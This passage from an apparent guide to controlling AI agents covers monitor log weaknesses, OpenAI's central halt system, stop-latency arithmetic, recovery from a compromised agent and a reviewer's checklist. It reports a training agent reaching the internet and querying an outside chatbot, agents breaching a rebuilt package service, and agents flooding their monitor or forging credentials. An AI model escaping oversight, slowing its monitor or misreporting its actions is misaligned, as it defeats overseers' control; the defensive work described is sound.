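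The system also had two smaller problems. It skipped damaged log entries without reporting them, so somebody has to count them. Some checks searched the whole log, which took up to 676 milliseconds at 50,000 entries. A few hundred decisions a day would produce a log that size within a month or two. An agent could slow down its own monitor by generating entries, so the owner should test the system with a year's worth of log entries.

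### How much an agent does before it stops

OpenAI can now stop a research job from one place. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how:

1. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
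2. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If someone has ordered a stop, that software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permission checks. The system fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the model stops answering. The job can be stopped even if the researcher who wrote it didn't include a way to do so, as 日本時事新聞 notes.

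If r is the number of calls an agent makes per second, the total before it stops is

calls = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an agent makes two calls a second, and its owner notices the problem after ten minutes and immediately orders a stop. The agent has already made 1,200 calls. If the halt takes 35 seconds to take effect, the agent can make up to 70 more, only about 6% of the total.

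People usually take longer to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the agent ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In the Hugging Face incident, a week passed between the first alert and the shutdown.

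| When the order to stop comes | Calls before the order, at two a second | Further calls during a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 1,200 | Up to 70 |
| Automatically, on an alert after 15 minutes | 1,800 | Up to 70 |
| After a 15-minute alert and 30 minutes of checking | 5,400 | Up to 70 |
| After 2.5 hours | 18,000 | Up to 70 |

The 30-minute limit in the third row comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff can't establish within that time that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly makes pausing the default when staff are in doubt. OpenAI's system now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In August, the company estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

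Stopping a model's output doesn't stop programs the agent has already started, such as a script that is copying files. The build agent's supervisor therefore also has to cut off the network and end every process in the virtual machine. Even an immediate halt can be too late, because a single call may be enough to publish a secret.

### Recovering from a compromised agent

After the halt, the operator has to assume that the agent used the time well. A sensible order is:

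1. *Revoke credentials.* This should cover every credential the agent could have read or created, including any it never used according to the log. An agent with a powerful token may have made itself a second one. The operator should then try the old credentials, because some services keep accepting a session after its password has changed.
2. *Keep the evidence.* The operator copies the machine's disk and memory before deleting anything, and compares them with the records held elsewhere.
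3. *Close the hole.* A rebuilt system with the same flaw will fail the same way. Agents got through OpenAI's rebuilt package service within about a day.
4. *Rebuild from a trusted image.* An image is a stored copy of a complete, working machine. Cleaning the old machine would require finding every change the agent made, while a rebuild depends only on an image from before the incident, stored where the agent couldn't write.
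5. *Distrust whatever the agent wrote.* This includes its code, its tests, its notes, anything it put in a shared store, and its own account of what happened.

The last step is the slowest. For the build agent, responders can work through the inventory of later readers. They can simply delete the agent's notes and temporary files. A colleague can rewrite a short repair faster than anyone can prove that the agent's version is safe. If the build server has already run the agent's code with the server's own credentials, the server needs the same treatment as the agent's machine, starting with the first step.

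The operator also has to decide how far back to discard the agent's work. The agent may have been compromised for days before the first alert. Unless independent records show that it was still clean at some later point, everything since the last rebuild is suspect. This is a practical reason to use short sessions that start from a clean copy, since they leave much less to throw away.

### A reviewer's checklist

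OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because it is hard to make such arguments rigorous for AI.

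A reviewer can ask for less for a single agent. Someone other than the agent should supply the evidence, and a missing answer should count as a no.

| What should be true | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The owner has defined failure | A list of things that must never happen, older than the test results, with a way to observe each one |
| Every protected action passes the monitor | A map of all routes out, including shared services, and a network record from a test in which the tester controlled the agent's whole machine |
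| The agent can't change its own rules or the code that enforces them | The inventory of what it can write and who reads it, with a failed attempt to change each control |
| Its permissions have a ceiling | The ceiling, the names of those who can raise it, and a refused request above it |
| An approval covers one exact action | Tests that changed the action after approval and tried to use the approval twice |
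| The tests match the deployed system | Version numbers and settings for both, and a test date later than the last change |
| Failure leads to denial | A list of the components the tester broke, with outside evidence that nothing got through |
| The tests would notice a missing rule | Results from removing the rules one at a time |
| Ordinary work still gets done | The share of legitimate tasks blocked, and how often users switch the controls off |
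| The log is complete and out of the agent's reach | A failed attempt to alter it, and a count of records sent and stored under heavy load |
| Someone can stop the agent in time | A timed drill from the first bad action to the end of the last process |
| The owner can recover | A drill in which old credentials stopped working and staff rebuilt the machine from a trusted image |
| One complete failure is survivable | An estimate of what the agent could read, change and send before the halt |
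| Testing continues | The date of the next test, and the changes that would bring it forward, such as a new model or tool |
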